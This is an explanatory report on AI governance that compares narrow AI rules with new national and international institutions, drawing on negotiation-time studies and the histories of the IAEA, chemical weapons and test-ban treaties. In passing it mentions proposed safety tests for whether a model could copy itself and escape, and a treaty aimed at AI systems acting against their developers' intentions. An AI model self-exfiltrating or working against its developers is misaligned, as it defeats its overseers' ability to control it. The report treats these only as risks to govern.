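# Targeted AI Rules Now or Lasting AI Institutions: Speed, Elections and the Record of Institution-Building

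## What are the two approaches, and why are they set against each other?

AI governance is the laws, agencies and international agreements that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Since 2023 politicians, officials and AI companies have disagreed about where governments should begin. Some want to pass narrow rules quickly and have existing bodies enforce them. Others want to build new institutions, at home or jointly with other states, which take longer to set up but may last longer. The choice is political as well as technical, because elected leaders hold office for a few years at a time and a measure that works next year may suit them better than one that takes five.

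### Three options

A *targeted measure* is a rule aimed at one defined AI risk, product or group of developers, and an existing body usually enforces it. A simple example is a duty to label AI-generated images. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested such a duty to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Senator Mazie Hirono replied that it would not require a whole licensing scheme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

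A *new regulator* is a body that a national government or the European Union (EU) creates to oversee AI, either as an independent agency or inside an existing department. In 2023, Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create one. According to TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*, the agency would have overseen both AI and digital platforms.

An *international AI body* is an organisation that several states set up to study, set standards for, inspect or restrict AI. The United Nations (UN) now has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI but make no rules. Other designs would require much more of their members. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, which range from scientific panels through joint research projects to organisations that enforce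 restrictions. Governments will find it far easier to agree on a body that writes reports than on one that sends inspectors into laboratories.

Whether an approach is near-term or long-term is a separate question from whether it is national or international. International bodies can be set up quickly. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced plans for an advisory body on AI, and it began work on 26 October with 39 members from 33 countries and a 12-month mandate, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. *International AI Institutions* notes that small groups of like-minded states such as the G7 can also settle policy faster than the UN, because their members start out closer together. National lawmaking can be slow. At the same Senate hearing, Christopher Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican,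 both complained that Congress had still not passed a general law on data privacy, and Coons pointed out that industry had been asking for one.

Existing bodies can be international as well as national. The UN system already has agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications, and some diplomats would rather extend their work to AI than create a new body. National rules can also apply abroad, as US export controls on AI chips do.

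### From a proposal to a working date

Institutions go through roughly the same stages wherever they are built. Someone proposes the body, and legislators draft a bill or diplomats negotiate a treaty. The legislature then enacts the bill, or governments sign the treaty. A treaty must also be ratified, meaning that a country approves it under its own procedure, and it enters into force (becomes binding) only when enough parties have ratified it. The body then receives money, hires staff and starts work. The *working date* is the day a body first does its main job, such as an inspection, an enforcement action or, for a scientific panel, a report.

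The UN panel is a mild example of the sequence, since it needed no treaty. Most of the dates below come from the United Nations' own account of the panel, and the last comes from CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Stage | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The advisory body recommends a panel in its final report, 2024 |
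| Negotiation | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which calls for the panel, in September 2024, then work out its terms |
| Enactment | General Assembly resolution, 26 August 2025 |
| Ratification | None needed |
| Funding and support | Existing UN offices supply the secretariat |
| Staffing | Open call, 25 September to 31 October 2025; appointment of members, 12 February 2026; first meeting, 3 March 2026 |
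| First real action | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |

The report came just over ten months after the resolution, because enactment settles only that a body will exist. Someone still has to choose the members (in this case 40, from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries) and agree on procedure, and opponents can object again at each step. When the appointments came up in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At the same meeting, nearly six months after the resolution, the British delegate was still urging the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion.

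Even the working date is debatable. The UN had listed the panel's first annual report as the milestone for July 2026, but only a preliminary report came out that month. CADE expects the first full report to inform a meeting in May 2027, so counting only that report would add most of a year.

Ratification can delay a treaty even longer. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed this first binding AI treaty when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, the latest of which signed in June 2026. Only the EU has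 ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, and the page shows no date of entry into force, so it was still not binding on anyone two years after its adoption.

A national regulator needs no ratification, but it usually has to go through rulemaking, in which an agency turns its statutory powers into detailed binding rules. A targeted measure can do without a new institution and much of the hiring, provided that the body enforcing it has staff and money to spare. Whether enforcers have that spare capacity is one of the main points in dispute.

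### Terms of office

These timetables run alongside political ones:

| Office | Term |
|---|---|
| Member of the US House of Representatives | 2 years |
| US president | 4 years, with at most two elected terms |
| UK House of Commons | Up to 5 years |
| European Parliament | 5 years |
| UN Secretary-General | 5 years, and by custom no more than two terms |

The *electoral horizon*, the time left before the next election, matters to politicians because results must show within it to earn votes. A US representative who takes a seat in January has about 22 months. The ten months from the UN resolution to the panel's first report would fit within that time, but the 32 months from the start of the advisory body's work would not.

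People also leave office while a project is under way. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak supported the idea of an international AI watchdog in 2023 and lost power in July 2024. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under one president and voted against the UN panel's appointments under the next. On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He answers to no electorate, but his term ends on 31 December, and in early December the Security Council still could not agree on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

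### How the dispute arose in 2023

Altman appeared before the Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Asked for concrete reforms, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. He also said an international authority was less naive than it sounded, because governments had already created one for nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a cabinet-level organisation in Washington and suggested a global agency too. Pillsbury, a law firm, counted senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey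 Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal agency, so the idea had bipartisan support from the start.

The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. Graham was incredulous. She later explained to Coons that "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now". Existing authorities had said they could regulate in their own fields, so in her view Congress should define the riskiest uses of AI and write rules for those.

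Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) expanded on the international half of the proposal. Superintelligence was the company's word for future systems far more capable than people. Altman and two co-founders wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. This body would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted no licences or audits for projects below the threshold.

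Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reports that on 12 June Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it". A US government consultation on AI accountability closed the same day with more than 1,400 comments, and the companies were split. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a new national agency. Google wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing standards body, to advise each sector's regulators and saw no need for a "Department of AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*.

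The UN tried to move first. Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, told TIME in August 2023 that he hoped member states could decide on an agency at a summit in September 2024, which he called "the right moment" to create it. Aki Enkenberg, an official at Finland's foreign ministry, thought it hasty to ask the advisory body for recommendations on a new agency before checking what the existing UN bodies could not do. Russia had already told the Security Council that it opposed any supranational oversight of AI. The summit produced the Global Digital Compact, which led to the scientific panel and a yearly discussion forum, neither of which has regulatory power. Altman's emphasis also shifted. Testifying to the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune contrasted with his testimony two years earlier.

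Much of the 2023 argument was about which steps should come first. OpenAI's plan had companies acting voluntarily, then individual countries, then an international agency. Altman conceded to Hirono that licensing was meant only for the much more powerful models he expected, not for those that existed then. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University, on a panel that TechTarget covered, wanted federal agencies to review their own capacity before Congress decided whether to create another. These positions could all fit into one programme, but they compete for the limited time that legislatures and diplomatic services have for AI.

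### The case for each side

Supporters of targeted measures start with harm that is happening now or is close at hand. Fraud, discriminatory hiring software and false election notices fall in fields that agencies already police, with investigators and legal powers in place. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the panel that the US government had 2.1 million civilian employees and 50 independent regulatory bodies, and that almost every agency was looking at how AI affected its work. On this view, regulation should target outcomes, such as discrimination in housing or lending, and the agency that knows housing should judge housing cases. They argue that hospitals and transport companies use AI so differently that a single regulator would either be overstretched or write rules that suit neither, and that a licence requirement would favour the large firms that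 can most easily get one. An international inspectorate would be harder still, because the United States and China would have to open their most advanced laboratories to foreigners. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military think tank, told TIME in 2023 that cooperation on dangerous technologies was at a "30-year low". A leader may spend a term on such a project and leave office with nothing in force, while a narrow rule passed in the first year can be protecting people by the second, in time for voters to see the result.

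Supporters of lasting institutions doubt that the existing agencies can do the job. Coons told Montgomery that they were short of resources and lacked many of the statutory powers they needed, and NIST, which had written a framework for managing AI risk, had no authority to enforce it. A rule written for one product goes out of date as the product changes. Marcus argued that there were so many risks, and the field moved so fast, that some agency had to monitor them full-time. The senators repeatedly cited social media, where Congress had shielded young companies from liability for what their users posted and then, in Durbin's and Coons's view, failed to deal with the damage. National rules also do little about systems built in other countries. And if an institution takes years to start working, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. The UN panel also warned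 in its 2026 report that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may have missed their chance by the time the evidence is clear. Drexel doubted grand agreements, but thought it could be prudent to found a body that requires very little of its members at first, so that they can build on it if a serious accident changes their minds.

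## How long do international agreements take to negotiate?

On average, governments that conclude an international agreement spend two to three years negotiating it. The figure depends on which negotiations researchers count and which dates they use as the start and end. Individual cases vary widely. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders 2016) reports that trade agreements took from just under one year (the Pan-Arab Free Trade Area) to more than ten (Panama and Chile) between the start of talks and entry into force.

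### Where the clock starts and stops

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) has the broadest data. It measures the time from the first written proposal to signature for 168 agreements on security and other subjects. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, later used the same data to estimate how long an AI agreement would take, and put the average for agreements since 1945 at 2.9 years. Ratifying an agreement and setting up any new body take additional time.

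Simonelli found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks ran longer on security agreements but shorter on other subjects. This could count against starting at the UN if the United States and China treat advanced AI as a security matter. But the finding is a correlation. International organisations may take up the security problems that states have already failed to settle among themselves, in which case the difficulty of those problems would explain the longer talks.

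*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) uses news archives to measure the time between governments' announcement that talks would begin and their announcement of a deal. Across 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, the average was 28 months. Governments usually signed weeks or months later, after lawyers had turned the political deal into a contract, so this measure ends earlier than Simonelli's. It probably starts later too, since governments have already agreed to negotiate by the time they announce talks.

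Moser and Rose wanted to know whether complicated talks take longer. They measured complexity by the number of countries and by whether those countries came from more than one region, and used a standard model for durations:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks still under way at time t reach a deal, and h₀(t) is that rate for a baseline case. Each x is a feature of the talks and each β is its estimated effect, with a negative β meaning slower talks. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642, so doubling the number of parties cuts the rate by about a third (2^−0.642 ≈ 0.64). Talks that crossed regions had a coefficient of −0.687, or about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, while US participation made no statistically significant difference.

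In another version of the model, which simply separated two-party talks from larger ones, the two-party talks finished at nearly three times the rate. Talks between the United States and China would go faster because they involve only two parties, but slower because they span two regions. Moser and Rose left political factors out of their model, and these would probably matter more.

They turned to regional agreements because there had been too few world trade rounds to analyse statistically. In these rounds the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and since 1995 of its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), negotiate lower trade barriers together. The rounds grew much longer as the membership grew:

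| Round | Years | Participants | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | from 2001 | 153 | over 123 by 2012, unfinished |

The pattern has exceptions. The Torquay round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next round had 26 and took 16 months. The dates are also debatable. A second table, in the version Moser and Rose wrote for the economics website VoxEU, lists the Dillon round as taking 10 months instead of 22.

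That table also shows that the rounds differed in how much they cut tariffs, as well as in size. Each of the four rounds from Annecy to Dillon cut average US tariffs by only 3 or 4%. The next three each cut industrial countries' tariffs by 33 to 38%. Some of the extra years were probably due to these harder bargains rather than to the number of countries. But the first Geneva round cut US tariffs by 26% in well under a year, so a small group can sometimes agree on a lot quickly.

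Other research also suggests that more ambitious agreements take longer. Mölders found that deeper trade agreements took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, drew a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term ones, presumably because governments fight harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, examined 43 arms control negotiations and agreements and concluded that modest goals produce agreements faster but that those agreements do not last as well. A government in a hurry can therefore ask for a five-year agreement instead of a permanent one, but it will have to negotiate again when the agreement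 expires.

### Guest's forecast for the United States and China

In 2023 Guest used this kind of evidence to make a forecast about a hypothetical agreement to regulate training runs, the computing-intensive processes that produce new AI models. The agreement would include at least the United States and China and would require intrusive verification. It would aim to prevent catastrophes from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

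Guest began with reference classes, meaning sets of past cases similar enough to suggest how long a new one might take, and then adjusted for what is different about AI. There were five classes:

| Reference class | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
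| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Richer countries' nuclear safeguards agreements | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |
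| **Total** | **100%** | | **4.54** | |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. Safeguards agreements, under which the IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building any, account for more than 40% of that average but carry only a fifth of the weight. Their durations include any time that passed before talks began, and also ratification, which the durations for all the other classes leave out. Without safeguards agreements, the remaining weighted durations add up to 2.66 years and the remaining weights to 80%, so the average falls to 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

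There is a good case for dropping the class, since it measures something different. But it is the only class made up entirely of inspection agreements, and an AI agreement of this kind would depend on inspection. The lower average is the better guide to when leaders might sign, while the 9.4-year figure deserves weight in estimating when inspectors might have a legal right to enter a data centre.

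The classes also overlap, because the multilateral security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements. Half of the total weight therefore comes from Simonelli's data. Guest acknowledged that this overlap makes the range of outcomes look narrower than it is, and tried to allow for it by judgement. Yet Guest's final 90% interval, two to eight years, is slightly narrower than the range of 2.1 to 9.4 years that contained 90% of the weighted distribution.

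Guest's central estimate after adjustment was four years. The main reason for going below 4.5 years was that leaders who think AI could cause a catastrophe would have more reason to hurry than the negotiators in the reference classes had. They might also have a reason to wait, because a government that does not yet know which precautions work may prefer not to commit. Guest judged that the first effect would be larger, but there are no data to calculate either.

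The four years run from what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", not from the forecast's publication. After such a moment, concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible. The forecast assumes that this moment has already come among both policy elites and the general public, in the United States and in China. Even then, and with AI safety advocates pushing hard for an agreement, Guest thought it only about 40% likely that the two countries would negotiate seriously. This figure combines a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

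Guest expected little delay after signature, and gave a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be either fully in force or mostly followed informally. Frightened governments might start complying during the talks to show good faith. Guest thought two more months of work could move the figure to anywhere between 40% and 80%. The forecast also uses no reference class for how long verification takes to set up. This is a serious gap, because countries that distrust each other would want the checks to be working before they gave anything up. Informal compliance is also not the same as a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which governments negotiated without such fear, was still not in force two years after its adoption.

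Once alarm has taken hold, multiplying a 40% chance of serious talks by a 70% chance of prompt compliance gives rough odds of 28%, and that assumes every serious negotiation ends in a signature.

### The talks that failed

Negotiations often fail. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) tracked US and Canadian attempts to negotiate preferential trade agreements between 1980 and 2020. It included attempts that governments had announced and that had reached at least one round of talks. An attempt counted as a failure if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. Of 68 attempts, 31 (46%) failed. The failed attempts lasted 36.6 months on average, compared with 21.8 months for those that had succeeded or were still active.

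Moser and Rose's sample of 88 agreements includes no failures of this kind, because it contains only signed agreements that governments had reported to the WTO. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) argues that most research on economic treaties has the same flaw. In its data, 50% of US and Canadian trade negotiations failed, as did 33% of negotiations on investment treaties, which usually cover fewer issues. *Why Breakup?* (Hamanaka, 2018) adds that scholars tend to count both talks that collapsed and talks that never began as an "absence of FTA" (free trade agreement).

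Leaving out failures makes negotiation look quicker than it is. In Konken's data, the average for all attempts was 28.6 months, about 30% more than for the successful and active ones. The larger problem is that a failed negotiation has no time to agreement. Just over half of the attempts succeeded, so half of all attempts have produced a deal only once nearly every eventual success is complete. An average from concluded treaties estimates how long a treaty will take only if negotiations succeed, so before starting, a president also needs to know how likely a treaty is by a given date.

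A dataset of signed agreements leaves out proposals that never become treaties, and the proposal for an AI version of the IAEA could be one of them. OpenAI put the idea in writing in May 2023. Three and a half years later, no treaty has created such a body, and the wait is already longer than the 2.9-year average for agreements since 1945. If states eventually sign a treaty, researchers may add it to the record as a slow case.

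Guest looked hard for figures on how many proposed agreements governments conclude, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good general dataset. There are narrower datasets on arms control. Nelson's covers both successful and unsuccessful talks, and Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists the agreements that states have proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. If AI talks failed as often as the trade talks in Konken's data, the 28% above would fall to about 15%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right failure rate for AI, but assuming no failures is certainly too generous.

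The reasons negotiations fail are also relevant to AI. The failed negotiations Konken studied had almost ten parties on average, against just over three for the others, which again favours a two-country deal. But most of the breakdowns were with autocratic developing countries, and new leaders often let their predecessors' talks lapse. Stephen Harper's government in Canada held seven rounds of negotiations with Japan and ten with India, but Justin Trudeau's government halted both. Any four-year negotiation with the United States will overlap with a presidential election.

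Legislatures rarely rejected a finished agreement. Among all these attempts, Konken found only one agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, that governments signed but did not ratify in its original form. One likely explanation is that leaders who expect to lose a vote at home give up before signing. If so, ratification records make legislatures look more willing to approve agreements than they are.

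An agreement can also be signed quickly but commit the parties to little. When the United States could not get a trade or investment treaty, it often settled for a framework agreement, typically three to five pages long. It has signed 54 of these, and Konken and Lee found that they provided very little foundation for deeper agreements. Comparisons of negotiating times therefore need to account for what the parties promised.

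### How far trade and nuclear talks resemble AI

Trade negotiators have advantages that AI negotiators would lack. They can copy much of their text from earlier agreements, and their ministries have negotiated many times before. But they also have less at stake, because countries whose talks fail can keep trading under the existing rules. Konken argues that failures became more common after the mid-2000s partly because tariffs were already low, so leaders lost little by abandoning talks. The same reasoning supports Guest's adjustment for fear, since leaders who expected a catastrophe would lose a great deal if talks failed.

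Even when countries have strong motives to agree on one subject, a dispute over another can delay talks. China postponed trade talks with Norway in 2010 after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize. Mölders cites this as a sign of how sensitive negotiations are to political regimes. Talks between the United States and China would be at least as vulnerable to unrelated disputes.

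Nuclear arms control is closer to AI in its stakes, and the missing cases matter even more there. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn military secrets that help a rival. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they will not reach a deal, however much money it could save them. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count for itself, for example by satellite, and the two sides agreed to inspections only when both judged the risk to their secrets to be low.

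Guest's averages of 3.4 and 3.9 years for two classes of nuclear arms control agreements cover only treaties that overcame this obstacle, because governments found an acceptable way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman's account of the years between the world wars may be a better guide to what happens when governments find no such way. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit military aircraft because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared its defences were.

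AI looks more like the aircraft than the warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want an arms agreement to restrict the valuable civilian ones. The same data centre can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might see secrets that both the company and the government want to keep.

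Guest proposed regulating computing power, because an agreement can define what it allows more simply in terms of computing than in terms of software. If states could verify how much computing a training run used without seeing the model, the three-to-four-year averages would be a more plausible guide to how long an AI agreement would take. Guest therefore wanted researchers to develop and test ways of monitoring chip use before any widespread alarm about AI, so that negotiators would not have to wait for the technology once they had the political will.

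## Why do some international bodies start work quickly and others slowly?

After leaders sign a treaty, governments still have to ratify it, and somebody has to write the procedures and hire the staff before inspectors can start work. Some bodies have got through these stages in a year or two, while others have waited for decades. The table lists seven attempts since 1946. Most are in arms control, because that is where states have most often tried to check on each other.

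| Body or treaty | Proposal or start of talks | Text agreed | Ratifications | In force | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | January 1946 | Never | – | – | Gave up at the end of 1949 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | 26 on the day it began | July 1957 | First inspection in 1962 |
| Biological weapons ban | 1968 | By April 1972 | 22 required | March 1975 | No inspectorate |
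| Chemical weapons ban and its inspectorate (OPCW) | 1968 | September 1992 | 65 required | April 1997 | Operational in May 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban and its organisation (CTBTO) | January 1994 | September 1996 | 44 named states required | Not in force | Provisional monitoring, no inspections |
| Cluster munitions ban (Oslo Process) | February 2007 | May 2008 | 30 required | August 2010 | No inspectorate |
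| World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2025, without a key annex | 60 required | Not yet open for signature | None |

Start-up times, like negotiating times, depend on which events are chosen as the start and end. The IAEA legally existed less than four years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, but it didn't carry out an inspection until at least eight years after his proposal. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates the chemical weapons talks from 1968. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations, which would put the start in 1980. A working chemical inspectorate, in place by 1997, therefore took either 29 or 17 years.

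### The IAEA put off its hardest question

The IAEA was created after an earlier body, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, had failed. The UN General Assembly set up that commission with its first resolution in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* is the fullest account of what came next. It is an insider's account, since Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and worked at the agency until 1981.

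In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. It could punish violators, and no state could veto its decisions. Within a week the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which governments would outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months before discussing controls. Neither side had much reason to give way. Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme, and during the talks the US Congress passed a law against sharing nuclear information with other countries. The commission met 200 times without reaching agreement.

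Eisenhower's proposal of 8 December 1953 asked far less of other governments. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. Under the statute that the United States and its partners drafted, joining legally obliged a government only to pay a share of the budget. A member had to accept inspections only if it took nuclear assistance from the agency.

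The Soviet Union at first dismissed the proposal for an International Atomic Energy Agency. On 1 May 1954 the United States told it that the agency would go ahead with or without Soviet membership, and then worked on the statute with seven other countries, most of them uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and an enlarged group of twelve countries finished the draft in eight weeks in early 1956. When 82 states met in New York that September, the rules favoured the draft, because an amendment needed a two-thirds majority and states had only eight working days to propose one. They approved the statute in about five weeks, and it entered into force nine months later.

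The twelve countries that drafted the IAEA's statute also gave themselves places on its governing board. Nine were to have what amounted to permanent seats, and the other three would serve every other year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a collection of case studies, notes that the IAEA and the OPCW both reserve extra or permanent powers for technically advanced countries. Those countries have the most to inspect, and they are probably more willing to join a body they can steer.

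The IAEA's inspections came much later because its founders had put off the argument about them. A preparatory commission of 18 countries, whose staff worked seven days a week, got the agency ready for its first conference in October 1957. But the commission wrote very little about safeguards inspections because the West, the Soviet Union and several developing countries disagreed too much about them. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency should not set up a safeguards division yet, but lost the vote 17 to 6. The United States also weakened the agency that year by agreeing that Euratom, a Western European nuclear organisation, could check American nuclear supplies to its members. This kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

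The board adopted its first safeguards rules in January 1961, and they covered only smaller reactors. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and a government could reject any inspector. They made their first inspection in 1962, checking the design of a research reactor in Norway. Eisenhower had proposed the agency in his first year as president and it began in his fifth, but he left office before its first inspection.

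In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb may also have contributed. With both superpowers in favour, the board extended the rules to reactors of every size, and by 1968 to plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

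The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on virtually all their nuclear material. States that had already ratified it had to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days, so the IAEA needed a model agreement quickly. A committee in which 48 countries took part wrote one in under nine months. This second treaty gave the IAEA inspection powers on this scale almost 14 years after its founding.

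The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that to control nuclear technology, states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. This helps explain why the IAEA succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed. Another explanation is Stalin's death in March 1953, nine months before Eisenhower's speech. Fischer believes the Soviet Union would never have agreed to such an agency in Stalin's last years.

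### Inspection adds years

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Talks on both began in 1968, in the same UN committee. According to SIPRI, negotiators soon found a joint agreement too difficult and decided to deal with biological weapons first. They had a treaty ready for signature within about four years, with no means of verification. The chemical treaty, which has elaborate verification, took about 24 years.

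The two kinds of weapons also differed in how useful governments thought they were. Several governments thought biological weapons had little military use, so they had less to lose by giving them up. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and NATO wanted to keep the option of retaliating with them. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how many of the extra 20 years were due to inspection. But in the late 1970s the sides were still far apart on how much verification to require, among other questions, and the final terms were demanding. Governments must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under observation. Chemical companies must report on their use of listed substances and let inspectors in. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of another member, which may not refuse it.

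The speed of the biological weapons negotiations caused problems later. SIPRI notes that the lack of verification has made it difficult to follow up alleged violations. Government experts reported in 1994 that verification was possible, and members began negotiating an additional protocol, but major powers blocked it in 2001. More than 50 years after the treaty entered into force, it still has no inspectorate.

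Governments argued about inspection during the long chemical weapons negotiations, so the inspectorate could start almost at once. While countries were ratifying the treaty, a preparatory commission wrote the detailed procedures and set up the infrastructure in The Hague. The members' first conference opened in May 1997, a week after the treaty entered into force. Leklem reports in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* that it approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken. The IAEA had a hard-working preparatory commission too, but its staff had no agreed inspection system to prepare, and governments had to argue about inspection after the agency was founded.

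A much larger set of treaties suggests that governments often avoid the argument. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level, which has no oversight, is the most common and accounts for nearly 40% of the agreements.

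Wan and colleagues found that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, with no successor in sight.

They conclude that verification is possible only when there is "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the article, they say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of detecting it. This second description does not require trust, and it seems a better fit for two superpowers that had spent decades preparing to destroy each other. The chemical weapons talks are consistent with either description. They stalled as East-West relations worsened in the late 1970s, and picked up after 1986, when the Soviet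 Union and the United States began exchanging details of their stockpiles.

The Uppsala figures warrant caution because the analysis came out of a two-day research event, and a count of treaties by decade cannot show why the number fell. States may have stopped making verified agreements partly because the 1990s agreements had already dealt with the weapons that were easiest to inspect. Wan and colleagues also include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s in the era of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked those agreements with their own satellites. Still, if Wan and colleagues are even roughly right about political conditions, much of the delay in creating an inspectorate comes from waiting for relations between rivals to improve, and better drafting will not shorten that wait.

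The UN's scientific panel on AI avoided this problem because it inspects nobody.

### Ratification rules can give one state a veto

Some treaties specify which states must ratify them, as well as how many. The nuclear test ban has the most demanding rule in the table, because all 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it before it takes effect. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. The vote avoided the need for consensus, but any one of the 44 states can still block the treaty by not ratifying it.

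The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any of them can block it, and several have. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, it is still not in force.

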